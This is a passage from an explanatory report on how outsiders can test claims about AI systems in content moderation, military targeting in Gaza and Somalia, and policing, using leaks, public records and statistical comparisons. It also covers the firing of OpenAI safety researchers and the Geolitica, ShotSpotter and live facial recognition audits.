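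The first figure measures how removals begin, and it can improve even as the platform gets worse. If software leads to 3,880 removals and users' reports lead to 970, software accounts for 80 per cent of the total. If many users then stop reporting and removals from their reports drop to 120, software's share rises to 97 per cent, although the software finds nothing new and 850 more hateful posts stay online.

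Facebook replied that removals were the wrong measure, because it also showed doubtful posts to fewer people. It preferred prevalence, the share of all views that went to hate speech, which it put at about 5 in every 10,000 and said had fallen by almost half in nine months. The objection is fair, and prevalence measures harm more directly than either of the other figures. But Facebook calculated it from its own samples and reviewers' judgements, and a fall in prevalence could have causes other than AI. Without the leak, an outsider could not have worked out the 3 to 5 per cent figure from the 97 per cent figure, because they would not have known how many hateful posts were left up.

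### Checking that a leak is genuine

Journalists usually begin by checking whether the source could have seen the material and how they obtained it. They look for details that an outsider would be unlikely to know, inspect the file for signs of editing, and ask other insiders whether they recognise it. Before publication, they put the main findings to the deployer, which may accidentally confirm them or point out a mistake.

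The Israeli database did well on several of these checks. The army confirmed that it existed, and several intelligence sources described it as the only authoritative tally. The published totals were also consistent. The list had 34,973 members of Hamas and 12,702 of Islamic Jihad. These add up to 47,675, which is 22 more than the number of names, and this fits the explanation that a few people belonged to both groups but were counted once in the total. A careful forger could also produce consistent totals, so the arithmetic adds only a little confidence.

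The journalists could not run a stronger test because they obtained the totals without the names. With names, they could have searched the health ministry's published lists for the 8,900 fighters the army counted as dead. This would have tested whether those fighters were dead and shown how many were among the 53,000. The 83 per cent calculation assumes that all of them were.

A genuine document can still be wrong. Southern Command's figure of 17,000 dead fighters was a real military estimate, but the people who knew the database best thought it was nonsense. With testimony, the reporter can check that a source served in the unit and compare accounts taken separately, but readers have to trust the reporter. Fortune said it could not verify the claims about Lavender because all the sources were anonymous. Agreement among several officers is also weaker confirmation if they served together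 and heard the same stories.

### What the leaker leaves out

Those who leak are rarely typical of the people who could leak. Suppose 200 officers use a targeting program and ten of them approve its suggestions almost without looking. If a journalist reaches six of those ten, all six will truthfully describe careless approval, and readers may conclude that the whole army works that way. The testimony would establish that the practice existed, but not how common it was.

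In GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, published by a network of investigative journalists, Abraham describes two types of source. Some are whistleblowers who want other Israelis to know what is happening, and others speak openly because they believe that everything the army does in this war is justified. When people with opposite views of a practice describe it in the same way, it is less likely that critics are exaggerating. But neither type would include officers who check each target properly and follow orders not to talk.

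Leaked documents are also selective. A source with access to thousands of memos can pick the most damaging, and Facebook complained that critics had done this with the memos Haugen leaked. A database total leaves less room for selection, but a source can still choose which total to leak. Someone defending the army could have leaked Southern Command's figure of 17,000 instead, which roughly fits the official two-to-one ratio. Publishing the whole document helps, and so does asking what other records cover the same subject.

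### What sources risk

Sources stay anonymous because they can lose their jobs or their freedom if they are identified. In October 2025 the Israeli army announced a criminal investigation into the leak of a video said to show abuse at the Sde Teiman detention camp, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. The next month police detained Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, the army's former top lawyer, according to The Times of Israel (*IDF's former top lawyer said to have approved leak of abuse video*). The case did not involve AI, but any officer considering talking about Lavender will have seen the risk.

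Employees of AI companies who speak out mostly risk their careers. In an open letter quoted in Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024), current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind protested against broad confidentiality agreements. They argued that without effective government oversight of AI companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed staff, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, over suspected leaks.

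In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They were first accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Many people took this to mean METR, the evaluation group that OpenAI had asked to audit its part in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the audit, and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." He says the company told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR.

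OpenAI said that the three had repeatedly broken its rules on handling information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR. Later reports pointed instead to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another safety group. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with him. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the suspected leak was of model designs. Wang says she heard a different reason, which was that she had access to an executive's email. She says the company gave her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked.

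The three replied in a joint letter on 8 October. They denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and said they had neither leaked concerns about a new model to the press nor given confidential information to anyone outside the company. They were more worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access, and that colleagues were now afraid to speak up.

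Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. It gave the public no specific reasons for the dismissals, and the reasons the researchers report do not match. A company has to protect its model designs, however, and the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executives' meeting room. Disappearing messages make the dispute harder to resolve because they erase evidence that could expose a source or clear someone innocent. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared and with whom.

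Their letter also shows that staff can know things outsiders do not. It cites a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If employees expect to be dismissed for speaking to safety groups, fewer such warnings will reach outsiders, and a lack of complaints from inside a company will be weaker evidence that its systems are safe.

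## Harm before and after AI targeting arrived in Somalia

Outsiders can get the comparator that was missing for Lavender by looking at the same force before it had the software. Shabibi did this for US strikes in Somalia in an investigation that Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026.

Project Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the programme. The Maven team installed its computer-vision software at Baledogle, an airbase that US special forces used. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers" and partly because someone on the team already knew a commander there.

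### More strikes, and more deaths per strike

Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before Maven arrived with those for the two years after. The first three rows of the table come from Bot Mutiny, and the last row and the ratios are calculated from those three.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
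| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.4 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |

The threefold rise in deaths splits into a rise in strikes and a rise in deaths per strike:

3.2 ≈ 2.4 × 1.3

If deaths per strike had stayed at the earlier level, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

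Deaths per strike can rise because a larger share of strikes harms civilians or because each harmful strike kills more people. The published fractions imply that about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians, compared with about 31 of the 153 later ones. Deaths per harmful strike fell from about 2.8 to 2.5, so the rise in deaths per strike came from harmful strikes becoming more common.

Chance could explain the change in the share of harmful strikes. The following test, which is not Shabibi's, applies the standard-error formula for two rates to the rebuilt counts of 9 and 31 harmful strikes. The share rose from 14 to 20 per cent, a gap of 6.2 percentage points with a standard error of 5.8, so z is only about 1.1. If the underlying rate had not changed, a gap at least that large would appear more than a quarter of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from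 a fall of 4 points to a rise of 17. If "more than 1 in 5" meant 35 harmful strikes instead of 31, z would still be only about 1.5.

The increase in strikes, from 64 to 153, is much too large to be chance. A similar test gives z = (153 − 64)/√(153 + 64), or about 6.

Death totals are less stable than either of those numbers, because a few deadly incidents dominate them. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* recounts that in August 2017 Somali elders accused troops accompanied by US advisers of killing nine civilians in a raid on farms at Bariire. If the 25 earlier deaths include those nine, excluding the raid would show deaths per strike doubling after Maven arrived. If they don't, including it would show no rise.

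### What else changed in 2017

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that commanders had previously needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, but now needed only reasonable certainty. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that US forces could now attack anyone they considered a member of the armed group al-Shabab, whereas before, the person also had to pose a threat to the United States.

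Donald Bolduc, the general who then led US special forces in Africa, told The Intercept that the burden of proof for choosing a target "changed dramatically" and that his command carried out strikes it would not have made before. Looser rules would probably increase both the number of strikes and the chance that each one harms civilians, so they could have produced the whole pattern in the table without any software.

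The yearly figures fit that explanation. The Intercept counts 14 US air strikes in Somalia in 2016, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. For 2017, Amnesty International counted at least 35, according to the Mail & Guardian. The number of strikes had therefore more than doubled in the year before Maven could have had much effect, and it then grew by about a third a year. (These totals are lower than Airwars' because they leave out many alleged attacks.)

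Later events also suggest that policy matters more than software. President Biden's administration carried out 51 air strikes in Somalia in four years, according to Common Dreams, although the military had Maven throughout. After Trump returned to office and lifted restrictions on strikes outside declared war zones, the number reached 124 in 2025 alone, as DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia*.

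According to Bot Mutiny, Shabibi also says that lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors. The first change would tend to increase the number of strikes, since each needed fewer signatures. The effect of the second is harder to guess. The Nation reports a change on the Somali side too. A former head of Somalia's intelligence agency said the country's president had given the US military a "blank check" for air strikes.

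The way people recorded deaths also changed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London non-profit, gathered most of the information on strikes before 2019, and Airwars then took over. When Airwars rechecked the whole period since 2007, added more ground operations and used newly released military documents, the estimate of civilian deaths rose from 10–58 to 71–139. That revision covered the years before and after Maven, so it does not by itself bias the comparison. But a researcher in 2020 can find only what someone wrote down at the time, and outsiders paid more attention to Somalia in 2019 than in 2016. For example, Amnesty International's fieldwork for its 2019 report found 14 civilian deaths in five strikes.

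Better recording could explain the entire rise in the share of harmful strikes. If 20 per cent of strikes harmed civilians in both periods, and recorders found seven in ten of those strikes in the first period and all of them in the second, the recorded share would rise from 14 to 20 per cent. Official figures cannot show whether this happened, because by early 2020 the military had acknowledged only two civilian deaths in Somalia.

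### Whether the software worked, and whether anyone used it

Analysts at Baledogle disliked Maven. The software judged each frame of video separately, so the boxes it drew around objects flickered, and it marked far too many things. Manson told Hendrix that the analysts "very quickly stopped using it". She writes in her book, *Project Maven*, that it "may as well have been in a closet" (quoted in Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*). The Maven team then sent someone to work beside the analysts and adjust the display. Opinion began to shift when, during a live raid, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

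Reports of accuracy elsewhere vary widely. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes a trial in the Middle East in which the software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time after a few days, and about 80 per cent after just over a week. Engineers had updated it six times in about eight days. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that the first models were less than 30 per cent accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 per cent. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan had only a 30 per cent success rate in the Philippines, where people stood against jungle instead of dusty ground. In Somalia, the early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses.

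None of these percentages measures the rate of harm, and it is not always clear what they do measure. Suppose 100 people and vehicles are in view, and the software draws 80 boxes, 60 of them correct. It has found 60 per cent of the objects, but 75 per cent of its boxes are right. A box around a cloud wastes an analyst's time, while missing a child near a target could be fatal. Even if the software detected people perfectly, its results would not show which of them were civilians.

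Some evidence points to a benefit. *Point, click, destroy* describes a drone strike that US forces were about to launch when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him. When the Maven team later ran its software on the same video, it detected the shepherd in under a second. Lewis and Ilachinski hoped AI could give this kind of last-minute warning, but one video does not show how many false alarms analysts would also have to deal with.

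If analysts rarely used Maven, it is unlikely to have caused the rise in harmful strikes. Suppose Maven helped with a tenth of the 153 later strikes and the others harmed civilians at the earlier rate of 14 per cent. To produce the whole rise, about 76 per cent of the AI-assisted strikes would have had to harm civilians. If Maven helped with half of the later strikes, the share needed would be about 26 per cent, which is easier to believe. Rare use would also mean Maven had little chance to protect civilians.

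Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the figures support that conclusion. They do not show that Maven caused the rise. Shabibi does not say that it did, and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases. The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate, but many readers will take it to mean that AI caused the rise. The figures also do not rule out a benefit. Without Maven, looser rules might have pushed the share of harmful strikes to 30 per cent instead of 20.

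Palantir responded to the investigation by saying that the US military is now better prepared to win wars in a "responsible, precise, and technologically-dominant manner". This doesn't address the Somali figures. A better reply would have been that Palantir did not make the software that arrived in 2017, when Google was the main technology partner. Palantir began work on its prototype of the Maven Smart System in 2018, so the results from Somalia, good or bad, are poor evidence about what it sells now.

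### Comparing trends instead of totals

A simple before-and-after comparison assumes that harm would have stayed level without the software. An interrupted time series makes a weaker assumption, which is that the earlier trend would have continued. Researchers fit a line to the results before the change and see whether the later results depart from it:

Yₜ = a + b·t + c·Dₜ + d·(t − T)·Dₜ + eₜ

Y is the harm in period t, and T is the date the software arrived. D is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The earlier trend has a starting level a and a slope b. The effect appears as c, a jump at time T, or as d, a change in the slope afterwards. The last term, e, is random variation.

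The conclusion depends heavily on what researchers assume would have happened without Maven. Applying this method to the yearly numbers of air strikes, for example, reverses the apparent conclusion. A straight line through 14 strikes in 2016 and 35 in 2017 predicts 56 in 2018 and 77 in 2019. The actual numbers were 47 and 63, which would suggest that Maven reduced the number of strikes. This is weak evidence, because two points are too few to establish a trend and the new rules had made the line steeper.

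Airwars' incident dates would allow a better comparison. Strikes between April and November 2017 took place under the new rules but before Maven, so researchers could compare them with later strikes under the same rules. But there may be too few strikes to detect a modest change. Even if all of the roughly 35 air strikes in 2017 fell within those eight months, the share of harmful strikes would have to change by about 15 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

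Difference-in-differences uses a second place to estimate what would have happened without the software. If S₁ and S₂ are the harm rates in Somalia before and after Maven, and C₁ and C₂ are the rates over the same periods in a theatre without it, then

estimated effect = (S₂ − S₁) − (C₂ − C₁).

In Somalia, the rate rose by about 6 points. If it rose from 10 to 18 per cent in the second theatre, where Washington had loosened the same rules, the estimated effect of Maven would be 6 − 8 = −2 points, a small reduction in harm. If the second theatre's rate rose only from 10 to 11 per cent, the same Somali figures would give an estimate of 6 − 1 = 5 points, an increase in harm.

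### A study that could answer the question

A good study would need a comparison theatre without Maven, a record of what the software contributed to each strike, and rules of engagement that stayed fixed throughout. Each of its main assumptions could fail:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Without the software, harm would have changed by the same amount in both theatres | Fighters move into towns in one theatre and stay in open country in the other |
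| The rules for strikes stay the same | Washington loosens them in one theatre only |
| The software is in use from a known date | Analysts switch it off, as they did at Baledogle |
| The software in one theatre does not affect the other | Commanders move drones or experienced analysts between the two |
| Recorders find the same share of harm throughout | Investigators begin fieldwork in one theatre, or the phone network fails |
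| The software does not change which strikes take place | It finds targets that nobody would otherwise have attacked |

Researchers can partly check the first assumption, which economists call parallel trends, by seeing whether harm in the two theatres moved together for several years before the software arrived. If it did, the assumption is more credible, but something else could still affect harm in one theatre at the same time as the software.

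It is hard to find a theatre without Maven to compare with Somalia. Shabibi writes that Maven reached Iraq and Syria in the same month as Somalia, and Kraus reports that in 2018 it spread to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. US Africa Command also carried out strikes in Libya in those years, but outsiders could use them for comparison only if they knew that Maven had no part in them.

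The study would also need many more strikes than Somalia has had. A simple before-and-after comparison needs about 600 strikes in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 14 to 20 per cent. Difference-in-differences needs about 1,200 in each period in each theatre, because chance affects four rates instead of two. The Iran war had enough strikes, but hardly any of them were carried out without Maven.

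The military could solve several of these problems by giving some drone crews a new version of the software months before others in the same theatre and under the same rules. It would have to compare all the crews that had received the new version with those still waiting, including crews that received it but didn't use it. Counting only the crews that chose to use it would mix the software's effect with those crews' habits. Outsiders cannot run such a study, but they could ask whether anyone has run one.

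Since 2025, even a simple comparison of harm before and after AI targeting has become harder. DeCamp (2026), in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*, counts 106 US air strikes there between January and early December 2026, for which the military has published no casualty estimates.

### Whether extra strikes count as harm

The last assumption in the table raises a question that better data would not fully answer. If faster targeting leads an army to carry out more strikes, some of the additional strikes will kill civilians, and people disagree about whether those deaths count as harm caused by the software.

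The argument for counting harm from additional strikes is that it is a foreseeable result of what the product is for. Kraus warns that more efficient targeting could lead commanders to strike more often, including in places where civilians are at risk. Manson similarly says in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that casualties could rise if AI is used only to increase speed and scale. It would also be inconsistent for a company to claim credit for speed but leave out its results.

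One argument against blaming Maven for a larger campaign is that commanders and politicians decide how many strikes to carry out. Some extra strikes may also save lives. According to The Intercept, al-Shabab carried out nearly 900 attacks on civilians between the escalation of 2017 and early 2020, killing almost 2,000 people. A strike that prevented one of those attacks could have spared more civilians than it killed. But nobody knows how many attacks the strikes prevented, and US military intelligence still rated the threat from al-Shabab as high.

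Whether Maven led to more strikes depends on what had limited them before. Before Maven, the US military sometimes analysed as little as 4 per cent of the drone video it collected, Manson says in *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*. If commanders have permission to attack but too few analysts to find targets, software that does the analysts' work will lead to more strikes, and it is fair to count the resulting deaths against it. If they have targets but no permission, the software makes little difference until someone changes the rules. Bolduc's account suggests that permission was the main limit in Somalia.

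There were 89 more strikes in the two years after Maven arrived than in the two years before. At the later rate of 0.52 civilian deaths per strike, these additional strikes would account for about 46 deaths. All 46 would be attributable to Maven if it made every additional strike possible, and about five if it made a tenth of them possible. The lower figure seems closer to the truth because analysts soon stopped using the software.

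Extra strikes can also distort the harm rate. Suppose an army carries out 60 strikes and 9 of them harm civilians, a rate of 15 per cent. With new software, only 6 of 60 similar strikes harm civilians, or 10 per cent. But the software also finds 100 targets in more crowded places, and 26 of the strikes on them harm civilians. The overall rate rises to 32 in 160, or 20 per cent, although the software made the original kind of strike safer. A deployer's report of the improvement in the first group and a critic's report of the worse overall rate would both be true.

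The most useful report would give total harm, the overall rate of harm, and the rate for strikes the army would have carried out anyway. Outsiders can estimate the first two from public records, but the third requires the army's judgement about each target. This third rate matters more now than it did in Somalia. An official told Manson that the technology had raised the US military's number of targets from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had raised it to as many as 5,000.

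## Checking police software against police records

The US military publishes almost nothing about its latest strikes in Somalia, but the law often lets outsiders request much of the data needed to test police software. Police departments record crimes, when officers reach a scene and what they find there.

### Matching forecasts to crimes in Plainfield

Geolitica, a company, gave police departments new crime forecasts every day. Each forecast specified a type of crime, a police shift and an area of about 500 by 500 feet. In 2023 The Markup, an American news organisation, compared 23,631 of these forecasts with crime reports from Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, and published the results in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*.

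The reporters found the forecasts in January 2021 on an unprotected cloud server linked from a page on the Los Angeles Police Department's website. The server held nearly three years of forecasts for dozens of cities. The reporters got the crime reports, which covered 25 February to 18 December 2018, from Plainfield's police through a public-records request.

A forecast counted as correct if the police had a report of the same type of crime in the same box during the same shift, which lasted 11 hours and 15 minutes. The Markup enlarged the boxes to 600 by 600 feet because Geolitica's varied in size and some addresses were imprecise. The larger boxes made the test more lenient. Reporters also checked hundreds of addresses by hand, sometimes by comparing buildings with photographs in property listings.

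| Type of crime | Forecasts | Forecasts that matched a crime | Crimes reported | Crimes that a forecast matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 32 (0.6%) | 139 | 20 |
| Burglary | 10,141 | about 0.1% | 116 | 8 |
| All the types Geolitica forecast | 23,631 | fewer than 100 (under 0.5%) | 336 | 34 |

Geolitica did not respond to the findings. Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police told The Markup, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," and said that was why the department had dropped the software, which cost $20,500 in the first year. Geolitica's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who praised the program and described a robbery 10 feet from a forecast location. Guarino did not know of that incident, but it could well have happened, because even a poor system that makes 80 forecasts a day will produce a few striking successes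 that an officer would remember.

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the forecasting code.

### How a police visit spoils the test

If officers visit a box and no crime follows, the forecast may have been wrong, or the visit may have scared off a burglar, as Geolitica claimed patrols do. The police record would be the same in either case. Officers who spend time in a box may also notice and report crimes that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, which can make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

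To test crime-prediction software, researchers need to know which of its forecast areas the police visited. The Markup had forecasts for 38 police departments, but only two released any patrol records. The other 36 said that they had no such data or that it was not public. One set of records covered just a couple of days. The other, from Plainfield, showed so few visits that the reporters at first assumed most of the data was missing. Officials then explained that the department rarely, if ever, used the forecasts to direct patrols, and that any visit to a forecast area was a coincidence.

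The analysts removed the 129 forecasts that coincided with a visit and tested the remaining 23,631. They found no significant difference when they included the 129, which is unsurprising because these made up only about one forecast in 200.

None of the 44 robbery and assault forecasts that coincided with a visit was followed by a matching crime. That result was likely whether or not the visits deterred crime. Matching crimes followed 0.6 per cent of the forecasts for unvisited boxes, and at that rate, 44 forecasts would be followed by an average of only about 0.26 crimes.

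This method works best where the police ignore the software. If a department followed most of the forecasts, removing the boxes that officers visited would leave few to test, and those might be the places officers considered safest. Plainfield was therefore a good place to test whether Geolitica could predict crime. It was not possible to test there whether acting on the predictions prevents crime, because that takes a trial that varies the patrols.

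### Why a hit rate needs a baseline

A hit rate below 0.5 per cent sounds dreadful, but crimes are rare in any one place and shift. To judge it, researchers divide it by the rate that someone would achieve by choosing places at random:

baseline = crimes / (boxes × shifts)

improvement over chance = hit rate / baseline

Suppose police divide a city into 1,000 boxes and work two shifts a day, which gives 2,000 combinations of place and shift. If the city has one burglary a day, a random choice will be right one time in 2,000, or 0.05 per cent of the time. Software with a hit rate of 0.5 per cent is then ten times better than chance. If the city has ten burglaries a day, a random choice will be right 0.5 per cent of the time, and the same software is no better than chance.

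The number of forecasts also limits the hit rate. Plainfield had little more than one crime of the relevant types a day, while Geolitica produced 80 forecasts a day. Even if one forecast had matched each crime, fewer than 1.5 per cent of the forecasts would have been correct.

The Markup concluded that the software was only slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map", but its methodology includes no estimate of how many random guesses would have matched a crime. The Markup's figures allow a rough one. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or some 465 boxes of the size used in the test. About three of the 5,722 robbery and assault forecasts would have matched a crime if placed at random. Geolitica had 32 matches, although some were duplicates and they covered only 20 crimes. Its forecasts were therefore roughly seven to twelve times better than chance for robbery and assault,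 but only two or three times better for burglary.

Random choice is a very low standard, however, because police officers don't patrol at random. A study that The Markup cites found that half of Seattle's reported crime over 14 years happened on 4.5 per cent of its blocks. Someone who marked those blocks on a map would do about 11 times better than chance. Researchers identified the blocks in hindsight, which inflates that figure, but the comparison still suggests that Geolitica's best results in Plainfield were no better than a list of known trouble spots. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience. When her department complained, Geolitica warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

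The best baseline would be a simple forecast from the previous year's crime map, using the same number of boxes and the same shifts. The Markup has published its code and data, so anyone could add this baseline.

Unreported crime affects the hit rate more than it affects the comparison with chance. Americans report fewer than half of violent and property crimes to the police. If they reported half in every part of Plainfield, the true hit rate and the baseline would both be about twice as high, so the improvement over chance would stay the same. Some error remains because reporting rates differ between groups of victims. The length of the shift is a second problem. An officer cannot wait beside a house for 11 hours, so a correct forecast can still be of little use.

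### ShotSpotter's alerts in Chicago and New York

ShotSpotter reports gunfire that its sensors pick up, rather than forecasting crime. An algorithm flags sounds that resemble gunshots and calculates where they came from. A company employee then listens to the recording and decides, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police. City auditors have compared those alerts with what officers found when they arrived.

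*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) examined all 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts that led to a police response between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers filed a report of a probable gun crime in 4,556 cases, which is 9.1 per cent of these alerts, or 10.9 per cent of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. The study counted every homicide as a gun crime, which slightly favoured ShotSpotter.

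The inspector general also found that some officers had begun to cite how often alerts came from an area when explaining why they had stopped someone. If many alerts are false, the software may be leading police to stop more people without good cause.

In New York, auditors sampled eight months in 2022 and 2023. They counted an alert as confirmed if police found a gun, bullets or shell casings, a victim, a witness or video, made an arrest at the scene, or received a 911 call about the shooting. By that definition, between 8 and 20 per cent of each month's alerts were confirmed, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (2024) reports. In June 2023 the 940 alerts broke down as follows:

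| What police concluded | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded, for example firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |

Officers spent 427 hours that month on alerts they did not confirm. But they reached ShotSpotter alerts an average of 1 minute 38 seconds faster than 911 reports of outdoor gunfire. The police department argued that the real gain was larger because people hesitate before they call.

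ShotSpotter nevertheless usually met its contractual target of 90 per cent. The contract defined performance as

alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed).

False alarms don't lower this score, and they can raise it. In February 2022 the company sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, for a score of 105/135, or 78 per cent. Had it also sent 165 alerts for slammed doors, the score would have been 270/300, or 90 per cent. The comptroller did not accuse the company of doing this, but the contract gives reviewers a reason to send alerts for doubtful sounds.

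### How "97 per cent accurate" fits with few confirmed shootings

SoundThinking has claimed that ShotSpotter is 97 per cent accurate, and a consultancy it hired has checked the figure. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) examined every alert the company published in those years and calculated an accuracy of 97.6 per cent for 2022, when there were 270,367 alerts. An alert counted as an error only if a police client reported a problem and SoundThinking agreed after a review. The consultants did not listen to a sample of recordings or test the system with known sounds.

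Officers who find an empty street usually have nothing definite to report, so this calculation still counts the alert as correct, while the city audits count it as unconfirmed. The two methods can give very different results. New York's records for June 2023 are consistent with any accuracy rate from 13 per cent, if none of the unconfirmed alerts was real gunfire, to 95 per cent, if all of them were.

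The consultants considered whether clients report too few errors. Removing the clients that reported least lowered the accuracy by less than one percentage point. But this test only compares clients with one another, so it would reveal little if nearly all of them seldom reported false alarms. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) object that the company's figure leaves out errors that nobody reports, and that customer complaints cannot replace rigorous testing. New York's records support their objection. Police there labelled 5 per cent of June's alerts unfounded, ten times the 0.5 per cent false-positive rate that SoundThinking advertises in *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system*. Firecrackers may have raised the June figure, but a gap that size suggests that many known errors go unreported.

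The company also has a fair case against the auditors' measure. In a reply to the comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) argued that revolvers do not eject shell casings, that people who shoot from cars take the casings with them, and that witnesses often refuse to talk. It attached recordings of alerts that police had not confirmed and said anyone could hear gunshots in them. Those recordings weaken any claim that an unconfirmed alert is false, but because the company chose them, they don't indicate how many of the 771 alerts were real.

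SoundThinking's claim that 75 to 80 per cent of shootings in New York go unreported to 911 offers a rough way to narrow the range. If it is right, 20 to 25 per cent of shootings should produce a call. In June 2023, 89 of the confirmed alerts had one. If no unconfirmed alert did, since a call was enough to confirm it, those 89 calls imply between 356 and 445 real shootings, or 38 to 47 per cent of all alerts. The share would be 76 per cent using a Brookings Institution estimate for Washington, DC, where only 12.4 per cent of gunfire led to a call. But that estimate relied on ShotSpotter's own data, and any false alerts in the data would have been counted as unreported shootings. The true share in New York is probably well inside the range of 13 to 95 per cent, but these records are not enough to estimate it more exactly.

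Even accurate alerts would not prove that the system reduces harm. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) calls the idea that ShotSpotter should reduce gun violence a "wrong expectation", but two months later the company told the comptroller it was "a fact" that the system saves lives. Both claims can be true if faster help saves people who have already been shot.

Neither audit settled the argument over ShotSpotter. New York City's comptroller returned the renewed contract to the police in February 2025 because of procedural faults, not the audit, according to his office's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025). Chicago dropped ShotSpotter in 2024. In November 2026 its voters overwhelmingly backed a return to gunshot detection, and the city is preparing to test possible replacements, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return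 of gunshot detection technology*.

### False alerts and missed faces

Live facial recognition has a similar gap between two measures of accuracy. The system uses cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find, and alerts officers to possible matches. British forces have expanded its use quickly. London's Metropolitan Police says the technology makes the city safer, citing 962 arrests in a year (*Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, 2025). Some of those people were suspected of rape or domestic abuse, so their arrests may well have prevented harm. But officers would have caught some of those arrested anyway, and the force gives no comparison figure for arrests without the technology.

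The force also reported ten false alerts among more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003 per cent, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025). A British Transport Police pilot scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and had the same rate, although its only alert was wrong, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Dividing false alerts by faces scanned makes almost any system look excellent, because nearly everyone who walks past is on no watchlist. Dividing them by total alerts shows how likely it is that the system was wrong about a person whom officers stop.

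Eight of London's ten false alerts involved Black people. The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the share was half, and everyone faced the same risk of a false alert, chance would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18. If the share was 30%, chance would produce that result about one time in 600.

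Alert records also don't show whom the system missed. Sussex Police described its system as "100 percent" accurate because all 61 alerts in three months were correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. That figure doesn't account for wanted people the cameras failed to recognise.

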